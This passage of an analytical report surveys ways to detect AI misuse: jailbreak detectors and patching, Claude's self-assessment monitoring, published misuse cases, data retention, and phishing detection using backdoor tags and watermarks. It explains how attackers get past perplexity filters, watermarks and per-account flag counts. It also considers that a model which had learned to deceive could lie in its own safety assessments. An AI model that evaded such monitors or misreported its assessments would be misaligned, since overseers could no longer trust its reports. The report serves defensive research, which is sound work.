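If a *Z* of 2 is followed by one of −2, the total returns to zero. Five consecutive tokens with a *Z* of 1 raise it to 5, which would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 4. This detector had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.91, compared with 0.77 to 0.91 for the best filters that examine perplexity in short windows. The detector catches only strings added to the end of a request. Alshaalan and Rodrigues expect that attackers may learn to keep the change in uncertainty small, and they recommend using the detector as a first stage before a guard that checks meaning.

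### Patches and lasting fixes

A detector built from a weakness is likely to last if it responds to something that every attack of that class needs. If it responds to a feature that the known attacks only happen to share, an attacker can get through by removing that feature. For example, the attack strings of 2023 were gibberish because nothing in the search program rewarded readable text. The attack did not depend on gibberish, so attackers could get past the perplexity filter by making the strings readable.

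A successful universal jailbreak must, however, make a model answer many kinds of harmful requests. Piet and colleagues used this fact to build a second detector, the active monitor. When a reply appears harmful, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carries. The monitor then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and has a test model answer them. It flags the jailbreak if the replies contain at least five kinds of harm.

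The researchers tested both detectors on two classes of machine-generated attack that were absent from the training data. Among attacks that produced harmful replies, the retrained text detector caught 10% of one class and 14% of the other, while the active monitor caught 51% and 79%. This is good evidence that a detector based on an attack's effect can handle new wording better. The text detector was more accurate on familiar jailbreaks and needs much less computation, since the active monitor has to wait for the reply and then run up to ten more requests. The active monitor is therefore better suited to finding new attacks, which can then be used to train the faster text detector.

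Anthropic's exchange classifier is based on similar reasoning and checks a disguised reply together with its prompt. But to be both lasting and usable, a detector must rely on a feature that attacks need and most harmless requests lack. For dual-use work, there may be no such feature.

Developers can look for signs of a patch by leaving a whole source of examples out of training, as Fomin did when testing probes. Fomin also used this method to check how much each feature's weight in the detector depended on any one dataset:

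retention = the lowest value, over all datasets, of (weight without the dataset / weight with all datasets)

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.2 when one dataset is missing has a retention of at most 0.1, so it probably reflects that dataset's style more than harm in general. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were such shortcuts, depending on the model. Passing these checks does not show that a detector is secure against a determined attacker, because attackers who adapted their methods got past all twelve recent defences in a 2025 study that Fomin cites.

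Patches are still worth making because many people copy a jailbreak instead of inventing one, and a patch can stop the copies quickly. The success of weekly retraining suggests that regular patching can limit this kind of misuse, but it offers much less protection against a skilled attacker with time to find a new class of weakness.

### What publishing a weakness gives each side

The researchers who published the string-searching program in 2023 first warned the affected companies. Alon and Kamfonas think this probably led to broad blocking of the published example. But the code was also public, so anyone with enough computing power could produce new strings. Within about two months, Alon and Kamfonas had used the published method to test their filters, and so had Jain's team.

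The website that supplied much of *JailbreaksOverTime* had a similarly mixed effect, giving inexperienced users a ranked list of jailbreaks and later giving defenders a dated record of how attacks change. Defenders can now automate the collection of such material. The system in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) periodically searches for new jailbreak datasets and papers and adds them to the knowledge it uses for detection. Automatic collection needs safeguards, because attackers can supply examples that corrupt a guard retrained through rapid response, as *Rapid Poison* (2026) shows.

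*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* observes that most research on new jailbreaks contributes an attack method, but few papers release a test set for it. Defenders then know that a weakness exists but have to build their own test of whether they have fixed it.

The rapid-response results weaken the case for publishing large numbers of working prompts. If a developer can generate a useful training set from one example, it needs little more than a private report. Attackers can also generate variants from one example, and they need only one that works. Other developers may have the same weakness, but they could often test their own models using just a description of the class of prompts and the measured success rates.

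It therefore seems best to send working examples to the affected developers first, publish a description of the class after they have had time to retrain, and give the test set to researchers who can show a need for it. Peng and colleagues likewise recommend responsible disclosure and bug bounties, since rapid response works only if providers learn of a jailbreak before malicious users exploit it. This works less well for open-weight models, because people who have already downloaded one may never install the improved guard.

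## Finding misuse after the reply and across accounts

The rapid-response experiment assumed that a provider finds out when a jailbreak has succeeded. Providers find out mainly through offline monitoring, which happens after the conversation is over. This monitoring can also catch misuse that involves no jailbreak, where each request looks ordinary and only the series as a whole is harmful.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes such a case. One person in Bangladesh used Claude to write fake news in Bengali promoting the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024. A program using 29 accounts repeatedly sent Claude the same request for 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The person obtained at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which would take at least 100 requests. A real newsroom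 might send one such request, but it would be unlikely to repeat it that often from so many accounts.

### Counting flags by account

Even a mediocre detector becomes much more informative when its flags are added up for each user. Suppose a detector has a recall of 78%, a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors. A harmless user with 200 conversations gets two flags on average, and only about 4 such users in 100,000 get ten or more. A user with 20 harmful conversations among the 200 gets about 17. If investigators review only accounts with at least ten flags, they will find nearly all users with that many harmful conversations and disturb very few harmless users.

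In practice, errors are correlated. A toxicologist or a crime novelist may trigger the same false alarm every day, so an account can collect many flags because of its owner's profession. An investigator still has to read the flagged conversations.

The method also fails if the user opens more accounts. If twenty harmful conversations are spread over 29 accounts, most accounts get no more than one flag, about as many as an ordinary user gets. The investigator then has to link the accounts by something they share, such as the fixed format of the Bangladeshi orders, before counting flags. Anthropic banned the accounts and built detections around the operation's habits because it expected the person to come back under new names.

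### Self-assessment

Having a second large model read every conversation would be expensive. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, present a cheaper method, which Anthropic has used since June 2026. The model that held the conversation also assesses it:

1. Claude answers the user as usual.
2. Software adds a short instruction, which might ask Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation.
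3. Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason.
4. The software stores this assessment and leaves it out of the conversation, so it affects neither what the user sees nor Claude's later replies.

Suppose a user has Claude write a program that chats with hundreds of people on a dating app and gradually steers them towards an investment site. Claude might report this as high-priority fraud, record that there was no refusal, and explain that the program builds trust with strangers in order to ask them for money.

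The assessment takes little extra computation because it reuses results from the conversation. As a model processes text, the software stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again for the next token. When Claude finishes its reply, the cache covers the whole conversation, so Claude only has to process the short instruction and write a few more tokens. A separate monitor would have to process the whole conversation from the beginning, along with its own rules. A Chinese news report on the method, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computation at under 2%.

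Self-assessment needs at least as much computation as Anthropic's latest cascade of a probe and a classifier, which uses about 1% as much as the main model. But self-assessment can cover every kind of harm in Anthropic's usage policy, while the cascade screens only for the weapons described in its constitution.

According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained Claude for the task in two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, worked through the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. This stage trained Claude to produce only the assessment, not the conversation before it, so Claude did not learn to imitate harmful requests or the replies to them. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded Claude for using the right format, for correctly identifying harm, its category and subcategory, and any refusal, and for setting a priority close to the stronger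 model's.

Anthropic also left all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud out of the training data and tested Claude on them afterwards. Recall hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. Fomin got much worse results when leaving whole datasets out of a probe's training, though the two tests are not directly comparable. Claude probably did well because it could already recognize fraud and only had to learn how to report it. Model size mattered a great deal. Among four models tested at a false positive rate of 1%, the smallest had a recall of about 16% and the largest 96%.

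### What the 78% measures

Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues calculated these figures by measuring how often Claude agreed with another classifier, a stronger model with a written instruction. Nobody verified that the conversations that classifier flagged had led to harm or would have.

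Real recall could be lower than the measured 78%, because the stronger classifier used as the standard may miss some harmful conversations. If it catches 80% of them and self-assessment finds none of the others, self-assessment catches 0.78 × 0.80, or 62%, of the total. If self-assessment finds half of the others, it catches 72%. Some apparent false positives may also be harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. The main worry is that Claude, which learned the task from a stronger Claude model, has the same gaps in its knowledge as the classifier used as the standard. In that case, the test would count their shared mistakes as correct answers.

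Comparing two classifiers was still sensible, because people could never label enough ordinary traffic to find the rare harmful conversations in it. The comparison also shows how much accuracy Anthropic loses by using the cheaper method.

A false positive rate of 1% is high for a system that covers all traffic. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 conversations in a million. Self-assessment would flag 780 of them and about 9,990 others, so its precision would be about 7%. People would need roughly 900 hours to read all the flagged conversations at five minutes each. The priority score and the counts make the flags usable. 凤凰网 reports that software groups the day's flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious ones to the safety team.

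An administrator can also note in the hidden instruction that certain work is authorised, such as research on flaws in a named open-source system. Claude then accepts work on that system and continues to flag attacks on anything else. This can distinguish a security engineer from an intruder even when their requests are identical.

### Why the assessments do not block replies

When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live filter, the success rate of attacks fell only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 attributes this to the feedback attackers get when they are blocked, a problem Anthropic had also raised when it defended Fable 5's hidden safeguard. Attackers who don't know they have been flagged may continue in the same way, leaving more evidence each time.

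Users cannot report mistakes they never learn of. Users under investigation also keep receiving replies while investigators collect evidence, so providers still need detectors that can stop a reply.

### Can a deceived model judge itself?

In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (2026), O'Shei, a software developer, argues that self-assessment gives up an important advantage of a small separate monitor. The monitor may understand a conversation badly, but the attacker's prompt has not already persuaded it to cooperate. Self-assessment relies on the same model that the prompt has just persuaded to help, so it works only if being asked to reflect undoes that persuasion.

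There is some evidence that it can. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, an evaluation of commercial detectors posted on the forum LessWrong, found that language models often answer requests that they correctly identify as harmful. Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of such requests, and Mistral Large answered over 50%. A model that complies may therefore still have recognised the harm. But recognising a harmful question is easier than recognising harm at the end of a long conversation that still contains a jailbreak. The live filter's weak result fits O'Shei's worry and the explanation about feedback equally well.

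The objection is strongest for jailbreaks that act on the model itself and weaker for plain lies. If an intruder claims to be testing a client's network with permission, a separate monitor receives the same false story and has no better way to check it. Only outside information would help, such as the same account having claimed a different client every day.

Zhang and colleagues present self-assessment as an addition to Anthropic's other safeguards, so it only has to catch some of what the others miss. This reasoning seems fair when people are misusing the model, provided the other safeguards really are separate. It would be weak if the model itself were the problem, because a model that had learned to deceive people in its replies could also lie in its assessments.

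### What had happened by the time of discovery

Anthropic says that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed. According to 凤凰网, one investigation found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, and Anthropic sent evidence to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. Claude may have refused many of those requests, but no other safeguard had flagged the customer. In September 2026, self-assessment also led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to automate romance and investment scams.

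Late discovery is common in the cases Anthropic publishes. In November 2025 the company disclosed that suspected state-sponsored attackers had used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations for espionage. The model carried out most of the operation on its own. Anthropic disrupted the campaign, but only after the attempts had taken place. The method soon spread, and by September 2026 Anthropic had found similar techniques among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Free software now provides much of the same tooling, so attackers can keep using the method after their accounts are banned.

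Operations of this kind are hard to judge one request at a time because the software divides the work. In another espionage case, Chinese-speaking operators used an AI agent that divided the job among many others working in parallel. An agent with only one part, such as listing the services that run on a server, might be doing what a company's own security staff do every week.

Evidence of misuse is sometimes outside the conversations. A French advertising agency used one Claude account to write and rewrite articles for about 70 fake news sites, in some 20 languages. On 11 September 2025 the sites published nearly identical articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The sites also used the same hosting, which let investigators trace them to one operator. Anthropic banned the account and the agency and gave other companies a list of the sites.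 By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles, though most of those Anthropic found had few real readers.

Anthropic learned of a Russian operation in the Central African Republic from a tip by All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the mercenary group Wagner. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to write news with pro-Russian and anti-French talking points for a local radio station. Most of it looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. Claude refused a request to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, but Anthropic found the network only after the tip. The station broadcast the material daily, so listeners had already heard some of it by the time Anthropic removed the account.

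In Bangladesh, new videos may have kept appearing after the ban. A second program scheduled finished videos for YouTube well in advance, and closing a Claude account does not cancel them. Anthropic cannot follow an operation once its material is published, but it shared its findings with the platforms, which can remove such videos.

Misuse is harder to find when it comes through stolen access. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month, using only API keys (codes that identify a customer's software) stolen from Anthropic's customers. The activist's software switched between keys so that the attacks mixed with the owners' normal traffic. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions, before Anthropic stopped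 the attacks. In the example with ten flags, 20 harmful conversations were easy to find among 200. Among a company's 100,000 conversations, the same 20 would add about 16 flags to the company's 1,000 false ones.

Anthropic uses the operations it finds to improve its detectors. A study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 led it to extend its probes to new warning signs. Anthropic concluded that dangerous attackers now stand out by how they organise the model's work, and no longer by their technical skill.

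### How far the published cases can be trusted

Anthropic says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The cases help explain how operations work, but they can't be used to estimate how common each kind is, because a familiar kind of operation could be far more frequent and never be published.

Anthropic also has an interest in how its reports look. WDBO, a Florida radio station, carried a news story noting that the September report came out while the company was planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after a researcher announced his resignation over the industry's conduct. Reports of disrupted operations show that the monitoring works, but they also show customers and regulators how dangerous the technology is, which investors may not welcome, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

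Anthropic's admissions that it needed an outside tip in the African case and that intruders had already taken data in other cases deserve more trust, because a company would have little reason to invent them. Its statement that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos is harder to interpret. The strict safeguards may have kept attackers away, attackers may have preferred cheaper models with fewer interruptions, or Anthropic may have missed some activity.

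A fuller record would give the number of accounts investigated, the share that turned out to be harmless, and the time between an operation's first request and its discovery. The time to discovery would be especially useful to know because this delay limits how much harm offline monitoring can prevent.

### Thirty days of stored conversations

A provider cannot look for patterns in conversations it has deleted. Many businesses had contracts for zero data retention, under which Anthropic analysed their prompts and replies and then discarded them. Anthropic ended this arrangement for Fable 5, and from 9 June 2026 it kept all prompts and replies for 30 days, including those that passed through other companies' cloud services. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), an analysis for business customers, notes that the rule overrode existing agreements and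 that customers could not opt out. Consumers noticed no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

Anthropic gave several reasons for storing the text, including detecting new kinds of attack, detecting abuse spread over many requests, and correcting false positives. It promised not to train models on the text, to log each time an employee views it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. A bank or hospital still has good reason to object, because the text may contain confidential information about its customers or patients, and it must now trust Anthropic's staff, security and response to government demands. Forrester warns that safety monitoring and possible government access are now more closely linked.

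Keeping transcripts helped Anthropic when it discovered a mistake in its own systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers had flagged in contractors' chats. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these contractors before April 2026. It still had the transcripts, so it was able to have Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent in the affected period.

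Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic could check this only because it had the transcripts. The result still depends on Sonnet 5's recall, since people read only a small part of what it flagged and none of what it passed.

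Storing conversations for only 30 days also limits what investigators can find. If someone sends one suspicious request a week, only four or five are in storage at any time. Keeping the short assessments longer than the conversations would preserve the count of suspicious requests with much less private text, but investigators could no longer check whether an old flag was right.

### Keeping the conversations with the customer

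Providers have since looked for ways to monitor patterns without holding the text. By August 2026 OpenAI was testing one called Private Safety Processing, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The customer's data stays on the customer's own machines, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Automated systems examine related interactions together and send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the prompts or replies. Like Anthropic, OpenAI said it needs to examine more than one exchange because the risks with more capable models often appear only over time.

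Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta on 24 November 2026. It helps customers with zero retention find misuse spread across many requests, according to Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. Customers keep the conversations in their own storage at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under their own encryption keys and access rules, and Anthropic's automated systems look for misuse there. The 30-day rule still applies to subscribers who are not enterprise customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

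OpenAI's design sends a signal to OpenAI. Anthropic's sends the alert to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The customer has to employ people to deal with the alerts. *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) also describes customers investigating them internally.

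This may work better than the old arrangement for a large company. Its security team knows which employees test networks as part of their job and can ask a colleague about a strange request, so it should resolve many false alarms faster than Anthropic could. The company also has a strong reason to act when an outsider is using its stolen key.

The arrangement is much weaker when the customer is the offender. An alert about the customer who sent more than 100,000 violations would have gone to that customer. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing whom to admit, and it tells organisations whether they are eligible to use Fable with zero retention. But choosing carefully does not solve the problem of linking accounts. The activist who switched between stolen keys left a few traces with each owner. If each owner received only its own alerts, each might have too little evidence to recognise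 a campaign unless they shared what they found.

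## Phishing emails and other harmful text beyond the provider's reach

Offline monitoring works only for someone who has the conversation, such as the provider or the customer. When a criminal runs an open-weight model on their own computer, nobody else has the conversation. The criminal can also leave out the guard model, train away the refusals and keep no logs.

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An attacker's requests to an open model never reach the provider's detectors. The detectors can still block requests sent through a reseller,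 but a flag doesn't identify the attacker because the account belongs to somebody else.

Open models are good enough for much of this work. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open model released in January 2026, was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Those two models were only one to two months older. Writing a convincing email is much easier than these tasks, so a fraudster probably loses little by using an open model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring, in which case company threat reports understate what those attackers do.

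The NCSC's warning is about automated break-ins rather than phishing, but it illustrates an advantage of detecting attacks at the receiving end. The hacking software produces a lot of conspicuous network activity, so defenders can notice it without knowing which model is behind it. The agency says ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, although future tools may be less conspicuous.

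### Why fluent phishing gets past older filters

A phishing email impersonates a trusted sender to make the recipient open a malicious link or give away a password. The recipient's mail filter has the text, the sender's address and the links, but not the prompt that produced the message.

*Paladin*, a paper by Pang, Meng and colleagues for a security conference in February 2026, explains why the text of an email has become less useful for detecting phishing. Criminals used to write most phishing emails by hand and with little effort, so filters could look for simple vocabulary and badly structured sentences. A language model makes no spelling mistakes and can imitate a memo from the personnel department or a notice from a supplier. The fraud never depended on clumsy wording, and a fake invoice reminder can even match a real one word for word, except for the bank account number.

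A filter can instead use a language model to classify each email, as ChatSpamDetector does. Pang's team used ChatSpamDetector as their baseline. It caught about 80% of phishing emails in the main test, with a relatively high rate of false alarms, and took nearly 1,000 times as long as the method they propose. They ran it on the same models that wrote the emails. Those models all date from 2024 or earlier, so a current one would probably do better, but the filter would still have to run a large model on every email.

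### Paladin: a hidden tag in phishing emails

Paladin makes the model mark its own phishing emails. It assumes that criminals will obtain the model and modify it, so the marking has to be built into the model's weights.

1. Before releasing a model, the developer fine-tunes it on phishing requests whose answers contain a hidden tag, and on ordinary requests whose answers do not.
2. The developer publishes the model, and a criminal downloads it, perhaps trains it further, and sells access to it.
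3. A customer asks for a phishing email, and the request triggers the tag.
4. The recipient's mail filter searches the email for the tag.

The trigger can be explicit, meaning that the request contains the phrase "phishing email", or implicit, meaning that it asks for such an email in other words. The tag can also take two forms. An explicit tag is an invisible character of zero width near the greeting or the subject line, which a simple text search can find. An implicit tag is a slight shift in the choice of words. To find it, the filter computes how probable the email is according to the tagged model and according to the original one:

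shift = (1/*t*) Σ (log *p*ᵢ in the tagged model − log *p*ᵢ in the original model)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i* and *t* is the number of tokens. A text with an unusually large shift probably came from the tagged model in response to a phishing request. Without the tag, the two models should assign the text about the same probability.

Pang and colleagues tried all four combinations on Llama 2. The ranges below cover four settings for how many parameters the fine-tuning could adjust.

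| Trigger | Tag | Phishing emails detected | Time for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Explicit | 99.3% to 99.8% | under 1 second |
| Implicit | Explicit | 47.6% to 52.3% | under 1 second |
| Explicit | Implicit | 71.0% to 76.5% | 244 to 368 seconds |
| Implicit | Implicit | 74.8% to 84.5% | 156 to 272 seconds |

The paper's abstract gives a detection accuracy above 90% in all scenarios, but only the first combination reached that here. That combination is also the least realistic, since a criminal doesn't need to use the phrase "phishing email". Implicit tags did about as well as ChatSpamDetector and took nearly as long, and the researchers consider these tags impractical on a large scale.

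The way the developer trains the model also matters. The table shows results for plain imitation of tagged examples. The researchers tried two other methods, one that trains on pairs of better and worse answers and one that rewards the model for tagging correctly. Both changed the model's output less, which makes it harder for a criminal to notice that the developer has altered the model. The team trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with explicit triggers and tags, then left the trigger phrase out of the requests:

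| Training method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.4% to 14.3% | 0.8% to 4.7% | 1.1% to 8.2% |
| Pairs of answers | 44.2% to 92.1% | 82.3% to 98.8% | 35.3% to 42.7% |
| Reward | 29.2% to 42.5% | 37.1% to 54.7% | 29.9% to 36.4% |
| ChatSpamDetector | 81.3% | 81.7% | 43.6% |

The models trained by imitation had learned to respond to a phrase, and they rarely added the tag without it. The Llama 3 models trained on pairs of answers tagged most phishing emails, but only because they tagged nearly everything. In the main test, fewer than 20% of their harmless emails passed as safe. The results for Llama 2 are more encouraging, though they vary a great deal with the training settings.

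### Can a criminal remove the tag?

Pang and colleagues tested two ways a criminal unaware of the tag might disrupt it. Jailbreak prompts had little effect, and detection stayed between 82% and 100% for all three training methods. Further fine-tuning on 250 untagged phishing emails reduced detection by more than 30% for the combination of explicit trigger and explicit tag, but hardly affected the other three combinations. The simulated criminal had few examples and adjusted few parameters, so these results don't cover a criminal with more resources.

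A criminal who knows about the tag is a much greater problem. The researchers acknowledge that such a criminal can easily remove it with further training, and that ordinary text clean-up can delete an invisible character. The method therefore depends on secrecy, but every company whose mail filter looks for an explicit tag has to know what the tag is, so it will leak sooner as more companies use it.

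Paladin uses a backdoor for detection. A backdoor is a hidden link between a trigger and a response, which an attacker normally plants by tampering with a model's training data. In Paladin, the developer plants it before releasing the model, and a criminal who downloads the model doesn't know it is there. The method therefore depends on the developer's cooperation. It does nothing about models that people have already downloaded, and a criminal can choose one whose developer did not take part. Honest users also have to accept a model with undisclosed behaviour, which they may reasonably dislike even when the purpose is good.

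### How a watermark becomes a test of origin

Paladin tags only phishing, while a statistical watermark marks all of a model's text. In KGW, a well-known design from 2023, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each new token. It then makes the green tokens slightly more probable. The lists change at every step, so a reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can recreate them and count the green tokens.

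If each list contains half the vocabulary, text from any other source should have about half its tokens on the green list. For *g* green tokens out of *n*, the test computes

*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / (√*n*/2)

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is how much that surplus typically varies by chance. If an email of 200 tokens contains 140 green ones, the surplus is 40 and the typical variation is 7.1, so *z* is 5.7. Only about one in 30,000 ordinary texts would exceed a threshold of 4.

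An email of 40 tokens with the same 70% share of green tokens has a *z* of only 2.5, below the threshold. Heavy rewriting can also bring a longer email below it. If somebody replaces half of the 200 tokens and the new ones are green half the time, the green count drops to 120 and *z* to 2.8. The drop is larger in KGW, because changing one token also changes the lists for the next.

Anthropic introduced a watermark for Claude's text to comply with the European Union's AI Act. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. When "overcast" and "grey" would fit a sentence equally well, a random number normally decides between them. With the watermark, a secret key and the last few words determine that number. The watermark does not favour a list of words, and each word still appears about as often as before. Someone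 with the key can check whether a long series of choices matches what the key would have produced.

BLOPIG's technical explanation, *Claude now watermarks its text*, emphasises that the watermark needs a free choice of words. Dates, quotations and sums allow almost no choice, and computer code allows little. Anthropic says code generally carries less of the watermark than other text, so the watermark will be of limited use for tracing malware. The company also warns that detection is unreliable for short passages, which is a drawback for email.

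By November 2026 the watermark covered Anthropic's current models worldwide, including those customers use through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the detector is in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, police, journalists and researchers, and to companies that need to check their own Claude output. The examples don't include mail providers. An email filter would also need a separate detector for each developer, since each has its own key, and it might have to send people's private emails to those developers for testing.

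### Editing, paraphrasing and conflicting tests

In recent evaluations, watermarks survived small changes much better than a full paraphrase. In *ByteMark* (2026), researchers deleted 15% of the words from watermarked texts or inserted random tokens amounting to 15% of the length. SynthID's AUC for telling watermarked text from human text stayed above 0.998. The researchers caution that a high AUC doesn't guarantee high recall at a threshold set on unedited text.

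Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion after testing KGW, a related method called Unigram, and an open-source version of SynthID. They had a small language model paraphrase watermarked texts and kept only the paraphrases that stayed close to the original meaning. When the watermark was detectable to begin with, paraphrasing removed it in all 100 attempts for KGW, all 41 for Unigram and 58 of 59 for SynthID.

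Their detectors also missed 70% to 83% of watermarked texts before any paraphrasing. This probably reflects their set-up more than the methods, since they had only 30 texts for each method and all of SynthID's misses fell into a narrow band that their settings labelled uncertain. WaterPark, a larger 2025 study that they cite, found that SynthID had a recall of 99.8% on unaltered text. Moderate paraphrasing reduced this to 49.8%, and a single rewrite by ChatGPT reduced recall to below 30% for every method in the study.

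*VOW* (2026) paraphrased text with both GPT-3.5 Turbo and the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna, and likewise found no watermark that stayed reliably detectable. The best contrary result comes from *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026), whose detector kept an AUC of 91.2% after eight rounds of paraphrasing. However, those texts were 1,500 tokens long, far longer than most phishing emails, and their quality had suffered badly by then.

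A fraudster can therefore have Claude write an email and an open-weight model reword it. This takes some extra effort, and careless criminals may not bother. But someone who already has a capable open-weight model could also use it to write the email from the start.

### Detectors that work without a key

Other detectors look for features that machine-written text tends to have. They need no cooperation from the model's developer and can examine text from any source. Some compute how predictable the words are to a language model and treat very predictable text as suspicious. This is the opposite of the perplexity filters that look for gibberish in attacks. Others compare several such measurements, and a third kind is a classifier trained on examples of human and machine writing.

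Predictable wording is also common among people writing in a second language, who may have a smaller vocabulary and use simpler sentences. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an early test in which seven detectors wrongly classified more than half of the English-exam essays by non-native writers as machine-written, but made almost no errors on essays by American schoolchildren. When ChatGPT improved the vocabulary of the non-native essays, they looked more human to the detectors.

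In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran a much larger test of 13 public detectors, with their standard settings, on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, each in its original form and after professional editing. They calculated false positive rates only from manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which they could safely treat as human work. The table shows six of the detectors.

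| Detector | Originals wrongly flagged | Edited versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same editing made some detectors more likely to flag the text as machine-written and others less likely, although the author and the content had not changed. The detectors' scores evidently depend on style as well as origin. The low false positive rates at the bottom of the table are encouraging but incomplete evidence, because a detector that never flags anything would also have a rate of zero, and the test did not measure how much machine-written text these detectors catch. The test also left out commercial products, which may perform differently.

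Emails are harder to classify than the manuscripts in this collection, which had a median length of 950 words. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that most detectors recommend a minimum length. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools and universities, found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below its 300-word minimum, and many emails are shorter than that. Detectors also do poorly when people have edited the machine's sentences or mixed them with their own, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025).

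Watermarks have an advantage here because their test depends on a secret key unrelated to a person's writing style. A correctly calibrated test should therefore not disadvantage people writing in a second language. Calibration still matters, as false positives differed between watermarks in one test, where KGW and Unigram flagged none of 237 paraphrased human texts and Tamim and Khan's version of SynthID flagged 10 of 184.

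### Machine-written email and malicious email

Even a perfect test for machine-written text would be a poor phishing detector. Suppose a company receives a million emails, of which 1,000 are phishing, and that language models wrote 90% of the phishing emails and 30% of the rest. The test would flag 900 phishing emails and 299,700 harmless ones, and it would miss the 100 phishing emails that people wrote. Only 0.3% of the flagged emails would be phishing, compared with 0.1% of all emails.

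Many of those harmless emails would be largely human work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a press release could carry Claude's mark because its author used Claude to tidy or translate a draft. Anthropic says that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words to detect, but in a translation Claude chooses every word. A shopkeeper who uses Claude to translate emails to foreign customers would therefore send fully watermarked emails. A filter that blocked watermarked emails would bring back the discrimination against second-language writers that a keyed test otherwise avoids.

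Paladin's tag is much closer to evidence of malice, because the model adds it in response to a request for phishing. Suppose that 5% of the 1,000 phishing emails come from tagged models, that half of those carry a readable tag, and that five harmless emails carry it by mistake. The filter would catch only 25 phishing emails, but its precision would be 83%. Some tagged emails would still be legitimate, such as the fake phishing that companies send to train their staff.

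A mail filter also has evidence that doesn't depend on who or what wrote the text. A fraudster can reword an email at almost no cost, but still needs the recipient to do something, such as visit a website, pay into an account or reveal a password. The filter can check whether the sender's address is genuine, where the links lead and whether a familiar supplier has suddenly changed its bank details. These signals differ in what a filter can reasonably do with them:

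| Signal | What a positive result indicates | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Paladin tag | A tagged model probably received a phishing request | Quarantine the email, with exceptions for authorised exercises |
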